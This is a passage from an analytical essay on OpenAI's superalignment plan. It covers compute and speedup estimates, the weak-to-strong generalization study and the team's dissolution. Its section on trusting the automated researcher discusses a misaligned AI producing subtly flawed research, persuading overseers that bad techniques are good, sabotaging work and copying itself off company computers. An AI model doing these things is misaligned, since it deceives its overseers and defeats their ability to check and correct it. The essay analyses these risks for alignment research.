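The number of tokens per worker is much harder to estimate. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million output tokens for a month of 160 working hours, which is 100 a second. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* suggests watching whether a human workday's worth of output can stay in the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens. Ten million tokens in eight hours is about 350 a second, which would leave fewer than 6,000 copies in the illustrative example. A person writes far fewer than 350 tokens a second, but a model may write out long chains of reasoning, try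 several approaches and discard most of what it produces.

### Whether "millions" was plausible

Leike's remark about millions of virtual workers referred to full-time employees, who work about 40 hours a week. A copy of a model can work all 168 hours in a week, as many as 4.2 employees. The 200,000 copies in the example would therefore amount to 840,000 full-time employees.

With 14,000 chips, the higher figure for useful operations, and 10 tokens a second per copy, the pledged compute could run about 670,000 copies, equivalent to 2.8 million full-time workers. If each worker needs 350 tokens a second, the total falls to about 80,000 workers. Millions of workers were therefore possible only if each needed few tokens a second. A much smaller model, or large purchase orders in July 2023, would also have raised the total.

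Other estimates vary just as widely. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labor on tasks models can already do, so each chip equals two workers, compared with 20 in the illustrative example. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI's chips could run tens of millions of digital workers, while 01.me put the worldwide total in early 2026 at only 6.8 million.

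Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a worker. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens the models process in a day by the number of "effective tokens" a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. This treats a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought, which is reasonable only for tasks the model does well, so Denain and colleagues limited their estimate to a narrow set of tasks. The formula doesn't measure whether a model can do alignment research, and if it can't, even a million copies might produce very little.

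In practice, the amount of work done has grown much less than compute spending. The investor Tunguz, writing about OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own use of AI agents, noted that a 40-fold rise in compute spending had bought about three times the work-hours.

However, the difference between 80,000 workers and 2.8 million may not matter much for the plan. Even 80,000 is 4,000 for each member of a team of 20, whereas the schedule required research to go tens of times faster on a problem that would take people several decades. If the model had been good enough, the pledged compute could have supplied plenty of labor.

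The uncertainty over the yearly amount affects the number of copies less than the number of tokens does. In the illustrative example, 20% every year is enough to run 200,000 copies in the final year, while 5% a year is enough for 50,000. If OpenAI had released 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% in the fourth, there would have been enough for 140,000 in the final year. This delay would have suited a plan that needed most of its virtual workers at the end, but it would have left less compute for the research needed to build them.

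### Experiments draw on the same budget

All of these calculations use every chip to run the virtual workers, which leaves no compute for experiments. The alignment research Leike described is largely experimental, and he wanted to spend compute on much more than the automated researcher.

Jan Leike told Rob Wiblin that his colleagues had asked GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of some 300,000 neurons (small computing units) in the much older GPT-2. Doing the same for GPT-4 would have been very expensive, he said, and not yet worth it because the explanations weren't good enough. He also expected that using more compute to help human evaluators with AI would improve their evaluations.

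If half of the 10,000 chips in the example go to experiments, 100,000 copies share 5,000 chips. Each copy gets a twentieth of a chip, or a little over an hour of one chip's time per day. A human team of 20 with no virtual colleagues would have 500 chips per person. If 90% of the chips go to experiments, there are 20,000 copies with just under half a chip each. That is still a thousand copies per human researcher, and each copy has nine times as much computing power for its experiments as in the even split.

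The team would therefore probably not have wanted to run as many copies as possible. The best number depends on how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

### Alignment against capabilities

AI would probably speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research, so the ratio between the two speedups matters more than either alone. In the earlier example, where alignment would take 30 years and superintelligence is 20 years away, alignment research needs at least 1.5 times the speedup of capabilities research to finish in time.

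Leike told Filan that the smaller field gains more from automation, and alignment was certainly small. He told Wiblin that it probably had more than 100 people, counting all the work at OpenAI on learning from human feedback. He also agreed that 1,000 machine learning researchers moving into alignment would completely transform the field. Enough AI workers working on alignment could presumably do the same.

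But alignment gains more than capabilities only if it gets a larger share of AI labor than it has of human labor, and a 20:80 split of OpenAI's compute might have achieved that. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the company has 20 people working on alignment and 380 on capabilities, a 5:95 split, and adds 10,000 AI workers. If a fifth of them work on alignment, its workforce grows from 20 to 2,020, or 101-fold. The capabilities workforce grows from 380 to 8,380, or about 22-fold, so alignment's grows about 4.6 times as much.

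With a large amount of AI labor, the relative gain approaches

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

where a is alignment's share of the AI labor and h its share of the human labor. Alignment gains ground only if a is larger than h. At a company where a fifth of the researchers already work on alignment, a 20:80 division would leave the balance unchanged.

The next table keeps the same staff and 10,000 AI workers, but assumes that the amount of compute stays fixed while total capacity triples each year, so its share of the total falls.

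| Alignment's share of AI labor | Growth in alignment labor | Growth in capabilities labor | Relative gain for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (July 2023) | 101-fold | 22-fold | 4.6 |
| 6.7% (July 2024) | 35-fold | 26-fold | 1.4 |
| 2.2% (July 2025) | 12-fold | 27-fold | 0.45 |
| 0.7% (July 2026) | 4.5-fold | 27-fold | 0.17 |

By the time the automated researcher was due, alignment would have been falling behind. The table is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats all of OpenAI's chips as available for research, when the company needs many of them to serve customers. If half the chips served customers, alignment's share of the research chips in July 2026 would be about 1.5%. Its relative gain would be about a third, which is still a loss because it is below 1.

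If the research speedup is only the square root of the labor multiplier, the 20:80 split makes alignment research 10 times as fast and capabilities research 4.7 times as fast. Alignment's pace relative to capabilities is then 2.1 times what it was before, which would be enough for the 30-year problem in the example. If alignment's share is 0.7%, its relative pace falls to 0.4 times what it was.

All of this assumes that AI is equally good at capabilities and alignment research. It may be worse at the judgments particular to alignment than at ordinary machine learning engineering. If AI does 95% of capabilities research but only 90% of alignment research, the simple speedup formula gives 20x for capabilities and 10x for alignment, even if both have plenty of compute.

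### Keeping the share when AI labor becomes valuable

To hold alignment's share at 20% until July 2026, OpenAI would have had to give the project 27 times as much compute as a fixed fifth of its July 2023 capacity. When Filan asked whether the company intended to keep that share as it acquired more chips, Leike said it depended on how things went.

Leike's confidence that a good plan would get more compute is reasonable for the early years, when the team could use only a limited amount. But the plan needed the most compute just as the automated researcher started to work, and by then every other team at OpenAI would have wanted the same chips. The automated researcher could probably have improved the company's next model too, or done paid work for its customers. OpenAI would then have given up far more progress and revenue for each chip it assigned to alignment than it did in 2023. The original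 pledge did not commit the company to do this, because it covered only compute that OpenAI already had or had ordered.

Committing a fixed share of OpenAI's computing power to alignment would also not bind its competitors. If OpenAI had a quarter of the computing power that all companies used for AI research, and the others used none of theirs for alignment, OpenAI's 20% would be only 5% of the total. Leike told Wiblin that if capabilities became really powerful while alignment methods were still not ready, the leading AI companies would have to get together, put more resources into alignment and slow down their capabilities work.

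## Why many AI researchers may not make research much faster

The pledged compute could have run tens of thousands of virtual workers, and perhaps millions. That would have given OpenAI a very large labor multiplier, L, but the plan needed a large research speedup, S. S can be far below L because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other, experiments take chips and time, people have to check the results, and a misaligned system may supply results that are wrong in ways nobody notices.

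Most of the examples here use L = 50,000, which corresponds to a million virtual workers for a team of 20. For comparison, solving a problem that would take people 30 years requires a 27-fold speedup in the last year of Leike's schedule.

### Duplicated work

Economists often describe the return on extra researchers with a power law:

S = L^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The main reason λ falls below 1 is duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". For example, two firms racing for the same patent both pay for the research, but together they produce only one invention.

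| λ | S if L = 4,000 | S if L = 50,000 | L needed for S = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 332 | 1,947 | 111 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 224 | 729 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 26 | 59,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 9 | 14 million |

The column for L = 4,000 corresponds to 80,000 workers, the low estimate of what the pledge could provide. At λ = 0.5, 80,000 workers are more than enough for the 30-year problem. At λ = 0.3, even a million fall just short, and at λ = 0.2 the team would need nearly 300 million.

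We can't tell from the published estimates which row to use. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates of a related exponent, many of them from equations for firms' patent output. These estimates range from 0.10 to 0.56. If λ for alignment research fell in that range, a 50,000-fold increase in labor could speed up research by a factor of anywhere from 3 to more than 400.

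The range is wide partly because the effect of duplication is hard to distinguish from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model in which progress slows as technology advances, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In this model, the steady growth rate of technology is λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by a second exponent, β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. At that rate, technology grows by 1.4% a year if λ = 1 and β = 3.1, but it grows at the same rate if λ = 0.5 and β = 1.55.

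Only duplication matters for the superalignment plan, because people working without AI would also find later ideas harder, and the human-only time, N, already includes that effect. An economist who attributes slow progress entirely to harder ideas should therefore expect a much larger speedup from extra labor than one who attributes it to duplication.

Nobody knows whether λ would stay the same if labor grew far more than it did over those 85 years. Research effort grew 4.3% a year in that period, or about 36-fold in total, while a million virtual workers would increase the team's labor 50,000-fold within a year or so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a model in which progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. In that model, going from 20 researchers to a million would make research only 4.6 times as fast.

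AI workers may also duplicate each other's work, either more or less than people do. They could read each other's notes within seconds and have no reason to hide results from rivals, which should raise λ. But copies of one model have the same training and will tend to have the same ideas, just as a thousand copies of the best alignment researcher would probably explore fewer approaches than a thousand researchers who disagree with each other.

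### Work that has to happen in order

Some work takes a long time however many people are available. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, gave a hypothetical example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his example, aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before.

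A team of 20 could finish this project in 50 years, and a team of 40 could finish it in 25. Adding more people beyond 40 wouldn't help, so even a team of a million would take 25 years, half as long as the team of 20.

Soares presented the numbers as a simplification, not as estimates. He claimed that serial time is the scarce resource in alignment. He thought that many people could observe how AI systems behave in parallel, but that developing a theoretical understanding of minds, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them, probably takes a lot of serial work. He was arguing against alignment research that also brings powerful AI closer. In his example, if such AI is 26 years away, losing two of those years is fatal, even if the research that shortens the timeline also completes all 900 years of parallel work.

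One commenter on the essay objected that its examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. The commenter argued that engineering is much easier to divide up, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that an enormous number of engineers could help once somebody did.

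Leike wanted the remaining work to be overwhelmingly engineering by mid-2025, a year before the automated researcher was due. If the human team had managed that, it would have finished most of the serial thinking before the virtual workers arrived. However, Leike also hoped that an eventual solution would have theoretical guarantees. Those sound like the kind of work Soares had in mind, and the plan left them for its final year.

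Another commenter found Soares's argument convincing if success means a comprehensive theory of alignment, but less so if a practical "craft" is good enough for systems around human level. The bootstrapping plan could then start without a complete theory, because those systems could help improve the craft before anyone built stronger ones. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on superintelligence taking a while to follow.

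The most important reply is that AI can think faster. Suppose each copy works v times as fast as a person and there are n copies for every human researcher, so that L = v × n. Faster thinking shortens every step in a chain of reasoning and doesn't cause any extra duplication, so only n needs the exponent:

S = v × n^λ

If the 50,000-fold increase in labor comes from 5,000 copies per person, each working ten times as fast as a human, then S is 707 at λ = 0.5, compared with 224 for 50,000 copies per person at human speed. At λ = 0.3, it is 129 instead of 26. In Soares's example, researchers who thought 100 times as fast would finish the 25-year pieces in three months.

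This answers most of the objection for research that is purely thought. But a step in research is often an experiment, and a model that thinks 100 times as fast still has to wait for the result.

### Experiments need chips and time

Theoretical alignment research needs few chips, but it may be the hardest kind to divide among many copies of an AI researcher. Empirical work is easier to divide, but the copies then compete for the same hardware.

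How much the shortage of chips matters depends on whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can replace equipment with labor and keep making progress indefinitely, but if it is below 1, the equipment sets a ceiling on output no matter how many people the laboratory hires.

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated σ for American research between 1968 and 2019, using patent applications as the measure of output. They found a value of 0.7 to 0.8 and concluded that research capital is essential and complements labor. We can put their estimate into the standard formula for two inputs:

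output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are capital and labor as multiples of their starting levels, and a is the weight on capital. If capital and labor have equal weight, a 50,000-fold increase in labor alone raises output only 5-fold at σ = 0.7 and 12-fold at σ = 0.8. If capital also grows tenfold, output rises about 47-fold and 102-fold, respectively. The tenfold increase in capital would add more output than the 50,000-fold increase in labor did alone.

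These results depend heavily on the weights. If capital has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 rises from 5 to almost 17. The estimate also comes from the whole American economy, where research capital includes much more than chips, and from much smaller changes in the ratio of labor to capital. The estimate shows that a severe limit is plausible, but not what the limit is for alignment.

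The dispute over automated AI research in 2025 and 2026 is largely about this substitution. Redwood Research expected much more from faster staff than Forethought's interviewees did. Someone who expects a large speedup must believe either that σ is above 1 in AI research or that the ceiling is high.

There are some reasons to think it is high. With abundant labor, researchers can plan each experiment more carefully, look for bugs before a run instead of after it, and find ways to get the same information from a smaller model. Leike told Wiblin that his team did not always use the largest models and that many interesting experiments were possible on smaller ones. In one design, researchers split a set of questions into those a small model gets right and those it gets wrong, train a larger model only on the first group, and test it on the second. This costs little compared with training a new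 frontier model.

For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people whose desk work AI has replaced could move to running experiments, often in parallel, until robots take over. This matters less for alignment, because its experiments already run on computers and are limited by a shortage of chips rather than of people to run them.

However, small experiments can't answer every question. The team wanted to know whether methods that work on one generation of models also work on the next, and someone eventually has to test them on the next generation. Leike told Filan that people could keep using the current system during the months it takes to train its successor. But results that depend on the successor would still have to wait. If runs that nobody can shorten or overlap with other work take up a tenth of the project's original calendar time, the speedup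 can't exceed 10, and if they take up 1%, it can't exceed 100.

### Checking the work

Human review sets a similar limit. If people review every paper, and each review takes a tenth of the time they would have needed to do the work themselves, the speedup can reach 10, but only if every paper is worth keeping. If only one in five is, people have to review five papers for each one they keep, and the limit falls to two. Adding more AI workers of the same quality lengthens the review backlog without raising the limit.

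Leike was optimistic here mainly because he believed that evaluation is easier than generation. He gave Filan and Wiblin several examples besides the choice of a smartphone. Many problems in computer science, such as sudoku, have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. An employer can tell whether an employee is doing a good job without being able to do the job, and peer review takes much less effort than research. Sports viewers may not know whether a particular move was good, but everyone knows who won when the game ends.

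Alignment research is harder to evaluate than the examples of sudoku and games, because a sudoku has fixed rules and a game has a final score, while alignment researchers have no agreed standard for a good result. The real test of a method for aligning superintelligence is to build a superintelligence with it, and by then it may be too late to discover that the method was wrong. Wiblin raised this objection with Leike, asking how we can tell whether a model's advice on solving the problem is any good if we don't know how to solve it.

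Leike accepted much of this. He told Filan that the field had no ground truth for the task he cared about most. One remedy is to have alignment researchers label examples of good and bad research, but he pointed out that they are few and expensive, disagree about many things and may be wrong.

His answer was scalable oversight, in which people first train an assistant to criticize work, because judging its criticisms is easier than judging the work itself. Once they trust the assistant, they can use it to supervise a system that does something harder, then train that system to assist them too, and so on. If each assistant halves the time people need for a review, the limit on the speedup doubles with each one, from 10 to 20 and then to 40.

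The team could also test assistance without knowing the right answer to the original task. Researchers make a second version of a piece of work that is worse in a known way. They show one of the two versions, chosen at random, to people with and without the assistance, and count how often each group finds the flaw. The researchers only need to know that the altered version is worse, not whether the original was perfect.

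This test is sensible, but it is most informative about the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant. Imitating a whole research program that rests on a bad assumption is much harder than planting a mistake in a line of code, particularly if the evaluators share the assumption.

Filan raised a different worry about repeating the process. People might accidentally train an assistant to write criticisms that sound good rather than ones that are correct. With its help, they would then get better at spotting whatever sounds wrong to them, and would train the next assistant on the same mistake. Leike called this a valid concern and one of the key things the team had to figure out. He wanted to measure how often it happened by testing the methods on models the team deliberately trained to deceive.

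An early experiment at OpenAI suggests that AI assistance can't fully replace expertise. Leike said that when people who couldn't program tried to find problems in code with an AI assistant, they didn't know how to ask the right questions. People reviewing an automated alignment researcher's work would therefore need to understand a good deal about alignment themselves. Leike encouraged more people to work on the theory partly because they would at least be good at evaluating the system's attempts at it.

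Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. People can evaluate empirical research much as they evaluate other experimental science, but they depend more on argument and judgment to evaluate conceptual research. Carlsmith hopes that automating the empirical research first will make it easier to automate the conceptual research safely. The effect on speed depends on how long it takes to automate the conceptual research. If conceptual work took up a tenth of the team's original time and people had to keep doing all of it, the speedup would stay below tenfold.

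### Trust in the automated researcher

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI workers are honest, if sometimes mistaken. A misaligned one might produce work that looks good but is subtly bad. Leike told Wiblin that a system helping with alignment research would have a big opportunity to persuade people that certain techniques were good when they were not. Future systems could then gain power that nobody meant to give them.

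Bad results that get accepted make output an unreliable measure of progress. Suppose one accepted result in ten is bad, and each bad result cancels the value of four good ones because other work builds on it. Every ten results then contain nine good ones but add only five results' worth of progress, half as much as the team thinks. If each bad result cancels nine good ones, the team makes no progress, even if it produces a hundred times as many papers.

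Human researchers make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones, so they can catch each other's. Copies of one model are likely to share the same weaknesses, so asking a thousand of them to check a result may be little better than asking one. Science eventually corrects many mistakes, but that may take longer than the one year the plan leaves for its final stage.

Some critics of the 2023 announcement argued that this made the plan circular, since safely directing a system capable of solving alignment already requires a solution to alignment. Others accepted that one copy working at human speed might be safe but saw no reason to assume that a million fast copies would be. Filan suggested to Leike that the abilities a useful alignment researcher needs, such as creativity and planning, may themselves be dangerous.

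Leike replied that which abilities would come first was an empirical question. Knowing a lot of facts makes a model more useful but not particularly frightening. A model that could lie consistently or copy itself out of the company's computers would be much more worrying. The team could measure these dangerous abilities separately and compare them with how much the model helped. He was fairly optimistic that models would become very useful before they could break out, but said this needed to be measured.

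He also thought creativity was less of a problem than it sounds. Models have learned from the work of a huge number of people and can already produce stranger and more varied ideas than any one person, without pursuing any plan of their own. He thought a model that suggested excellent next steps for a paper would be valuable even if it only looked a few thousand tokens ahead.

Leike cited OpenAI's research on mathematics as evidence that training on small steps can work. The researchers used human feedback on every step of the solution instead of rewarding a model only for the right final answer, and this worked better. Leike did not know whether the approach would stay competitive with training on final results in the long run.

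Filan doubted that models trained on text would lack long-term goals. He pointed out that people write scientific papers to advance a project or a career, so a model that learns to predict papers might learn to pursue such aims too. Leike answered that training tends to find simple patterns first. Modeling an author's long-term goals and working out how they lead to the next word is very complicated, so he expected models to learn it late. That is a reason to expect some delay, but the delay may or may not last until a model can do alignment research.

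A deeper objection to small tasks is that research runs into unforeseen obstacles, and overcoming them means choosing a step because of where it will lead. People remain a bottleneck if they make those choices, but if a program makes them and strings the small tasks together, the combined system may pursue a goal even though none of its parts does. I don't think Leike's answer solves this problem, although people can inspect the individual steps more easily than the reasoning of a single large model.

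His last reply was that OpenAI could accept a less capable system if it was more trustworthy, because the only alternative was to hire more people. Researchers call this loss of capability the alignment tax, and here it reduces the speedup. If a more trustworthy system can automate 95% of the work instead of 99%, the simple formula gives a speedup of 20 instead of 100.

Establishing that a system can be trusted also takes time. Leike described to Filan a situation he particularly wanted to avoid, in which a system is probably aligned but a few experts are still worried. They ask for another week to run tests, the results are inconclusive, and they ask for another, while the company loses money by waiting. Filan observed that the delay would also be bad for safety if the system could be doing alignment research. Carlsmith treats deliberate sabotage by AI systems as a further problem, separate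 from the difficulty of evaluating honest work. Better tests would help with both, but people would need to develop them before they could rely on the automated researcher.

### From 50,000 times the labor to 15 times the speed

A worked example shows how these limits combine. All of its numbers are illustrative, and most of them are fairly generous to the plan.

If OpenAI had enough chips to run a million virtual workers, it would have 50,000 for each member of the 2023 team. Reserving 90% of the chips for experiments would leave 5,000 workers per person. With λ = 0.5, those workers would do research about 71 times as fast as the original team and finish a year of its work in 5.2 days.

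Some experiments can't be sped up. If they account for 1% of the original year, they add 3.65 days. If people also review one result in ten, and each review takes a tenth of the time the work would have taken them, reviewing adds another 1% of the year, or 3.65 days. The total is then 12.5 days, a speedup of 29.

Finally, suppose again that one accepted result in ten is bad and cancels four good ones. Real progress is then half of what it seems, and the speedup falls to about 15. A speedup of that size in the last year of Leike's schedule would be enough to solve a problem that would take people 18 years, but not one that would take them 30.

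The calculation assumes that the work, the experiments and the reviews happen one after another. If they overlapped completely, the total time would be that of the slowest one, and the final speedup would be 35 instead of 15. The table keeps them in sequence and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Speedup if all accepted results are good | Speedup after losses from bad results |
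|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 |
| Ten times as many workers | 41 | 20 |
| λ = 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| People review every result | 8 | 4 |
| People review one result in a hundred | 40 | 20 |

The last two rows keep the share of bad results the same, which is unrealistic because more review should catch more of them and less should catch fewer. A team that reviewed everything and caught every bad result would still reach a speedup of only 8. A team that reviewed very little would depend almost entirely on how well it had aligned the system. Ten times as many workers would raise the speedup from 15 to 20, but eliminating the bad results would raise it to 29 without any extra workers.

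## The team's ten months and what its dissolution shows

The limits on speed described so far apply to a working automated researcher, which the Superalignment team never built. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, about ten months into a 48-month plan and two years before the automated researcher was due. The team's best-known result from those months is an experiment on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model.

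### Weak-to-strong generalization

People will eventually have to supervise models smarter than themselves, but nobody can test this directly yet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Leike and Sutskever were among its twelve authors.

One reason to expect this to work is that a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor then only needs to draw out that ability. But the large model might instead learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. The same problem arises when a human rater rewards flawed work because the flaw is well hidden.

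For each task, the researchers took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its score on the task is the weak performance.
2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They trained the same large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. This score is the strong ceiling.

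The result is the share of the gap between the small and large models that weak supervision recovers, which the paper calls the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 90%. The PGR is then 15/30, or 50%. It would be zero if the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers.

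The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 standard language benchmarks, chess puzzles and reward modeling. They turned the benchmarks into yes-or-no questions about subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. Reward modeling means predicting which of several ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. It is the closest of the three to alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train models with human feedback.

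| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Method that helped | Effect of that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | Training through models of intermediate size | Higher PGR, especially for large students |
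| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences | About 10 to 20 points higher |

The large models almost always did better than their supervisors. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on the language benchmarks, the confidence method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. But no method worked on everything, and the results were weakest on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

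The chess result bears directly on the superalignment plan, which relied on each generation of models to align a slightly more capable one. In the experiment, a small model labeled puzzles for a larger one, which labeled them for a still larger one, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the final model. This worked better than a single large step, but in preliminary tests it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues judged that this simple form of bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

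They also found that the large models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy on the reward modeling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about five points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman model. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did.

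Later theoretical work supports the concern about copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's performance, which depend mainly on the weak model's quality and the training objective. It recommends using a weak model whose confidence matches its accuracy, and warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels.

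Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a smaller model's errors. Second, the models in the study had learned from text written by people, which probably included material much like the test questions. Superhuman knowledge will not be in the training text in the same way, so it may be harder to bring out. The researchers ran a small test of this second problem with image models that had learned without labels. These still did much better than AlexNet, the older image classifier that supervised them.

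A high PGR can also hide a serious failure. In the example above, a PGR of 80% would mean an accuracy of 84%, or six more mistakes per hundred answers than the large model would make with perfect supervision. Those six mistakes would be much more serious if they fell on the cases where a supervisor is easiest to fool than if they were scattered at random. The paper also left open whether a reward model trained this way would remain accurate once another model was trained to score highly on it, which is how developers would use it.

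The paper measured supervision, not research speed. PGR measures how well a trained model does a task, but not how long the task would take people or how much of their time the model would save. Even a PGR of 100% on every task would have left the research speedup, S, unknown. Better supervision could raise S indirectly by letting people safely check less of the automated researcher's work, but the team had no automated researcher to test this on.

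### The events of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike explained his reasons in a series of posts on X. BTW Media quotes him as saying he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

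Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarized the complaint as a lack of both resources and influence over the company's work. More chips would have addressed only the first problem, because a team with plenty of compute but no influence could have found a serious flaw in a model and still failed to delay its release.

Goldman (2024) reported the same day, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into the company's broader research. According to Kahn, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people remaining on the team that it would reassign them.

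Fortune (2024) listed eight other researchers who had left by late August, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left by then.

### The evidence on compute

Leike said on the record that the team struggled for compute, but he gave no amount. The half-dozen anonymous sources who spoke to Kahn gave more detail. They said the team received its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and that the amount was far less than 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down.

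According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, especially when they come from people who may have lost an internal dispute. But these sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which is an ordinary reason to stay anonymous. They agreed on the main point with each other and with what Leike had written under his own name.

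The refusals did not necessarily break OpenAI's promise, because the pledge set no yearly amounts and OpenAI could in principle have supplied most of the compute at the end. If the company's capacity tripled every year from July 2023, it could have delivered the whole four-year amount in the final year with about 3% of its chips. The refusals were a bigger problem for the plan, because the team needed compute early to have an automated researcher by mid-2026.

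In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". A footnote cited both the original announcement and Kahn's story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company and not to one team.

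OpenAI was right that the pledge was never for one team, but it was for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than "AI safety". For example, testing a chatbot for harmful answers before release is safety work, but it may do very little to help align a system much smarter than people. The answer on compute gave no figure for how much OpenAI had supplied so far or how much of that had gone to aligning superintelligence.

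Kwon's answer and the anonymous accounts can therefore both be true. The Superalignment team may have received a small fraction of the pledged compute while OpenAI still intended to spend the full amount on safety of some kind by 2027. The plan's chances of success depended on compute for alignment research in particular, and the only evidence about that compute points to a shortage.

### The testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

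More evidence about the company came out in court in May 2026. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, claiming they had abandoned the organization's charitable mission. The witnesses testified under oath and under their own names, but they spoke mostly about leadership and commercial pressure.

Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without the kind of work the safety teams did. The outlet also reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would disband both her team and Superalignment. That date is probably wrong for Superalignment,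 since several reports from May 2024 describe its closure.

Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The superalignment plan assumed that it was needed. OpenAI obtained computing power through its deals with Microsoft, so the plan depended on the commercial business that competed with it for chips.

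Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had compiled a 52-page document about that conduct. Natasha McCauley, a former board member, said in a video deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it.

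None of this reported testimony includes a figure for the compute that the Superalignment team received. The trial was also a poor place to establish one, because the legal dispute was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, and ABC News reported that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about the dangers of AI. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but that outcome doesn't show whether the team got the compute it was promised.

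### What the closure tested

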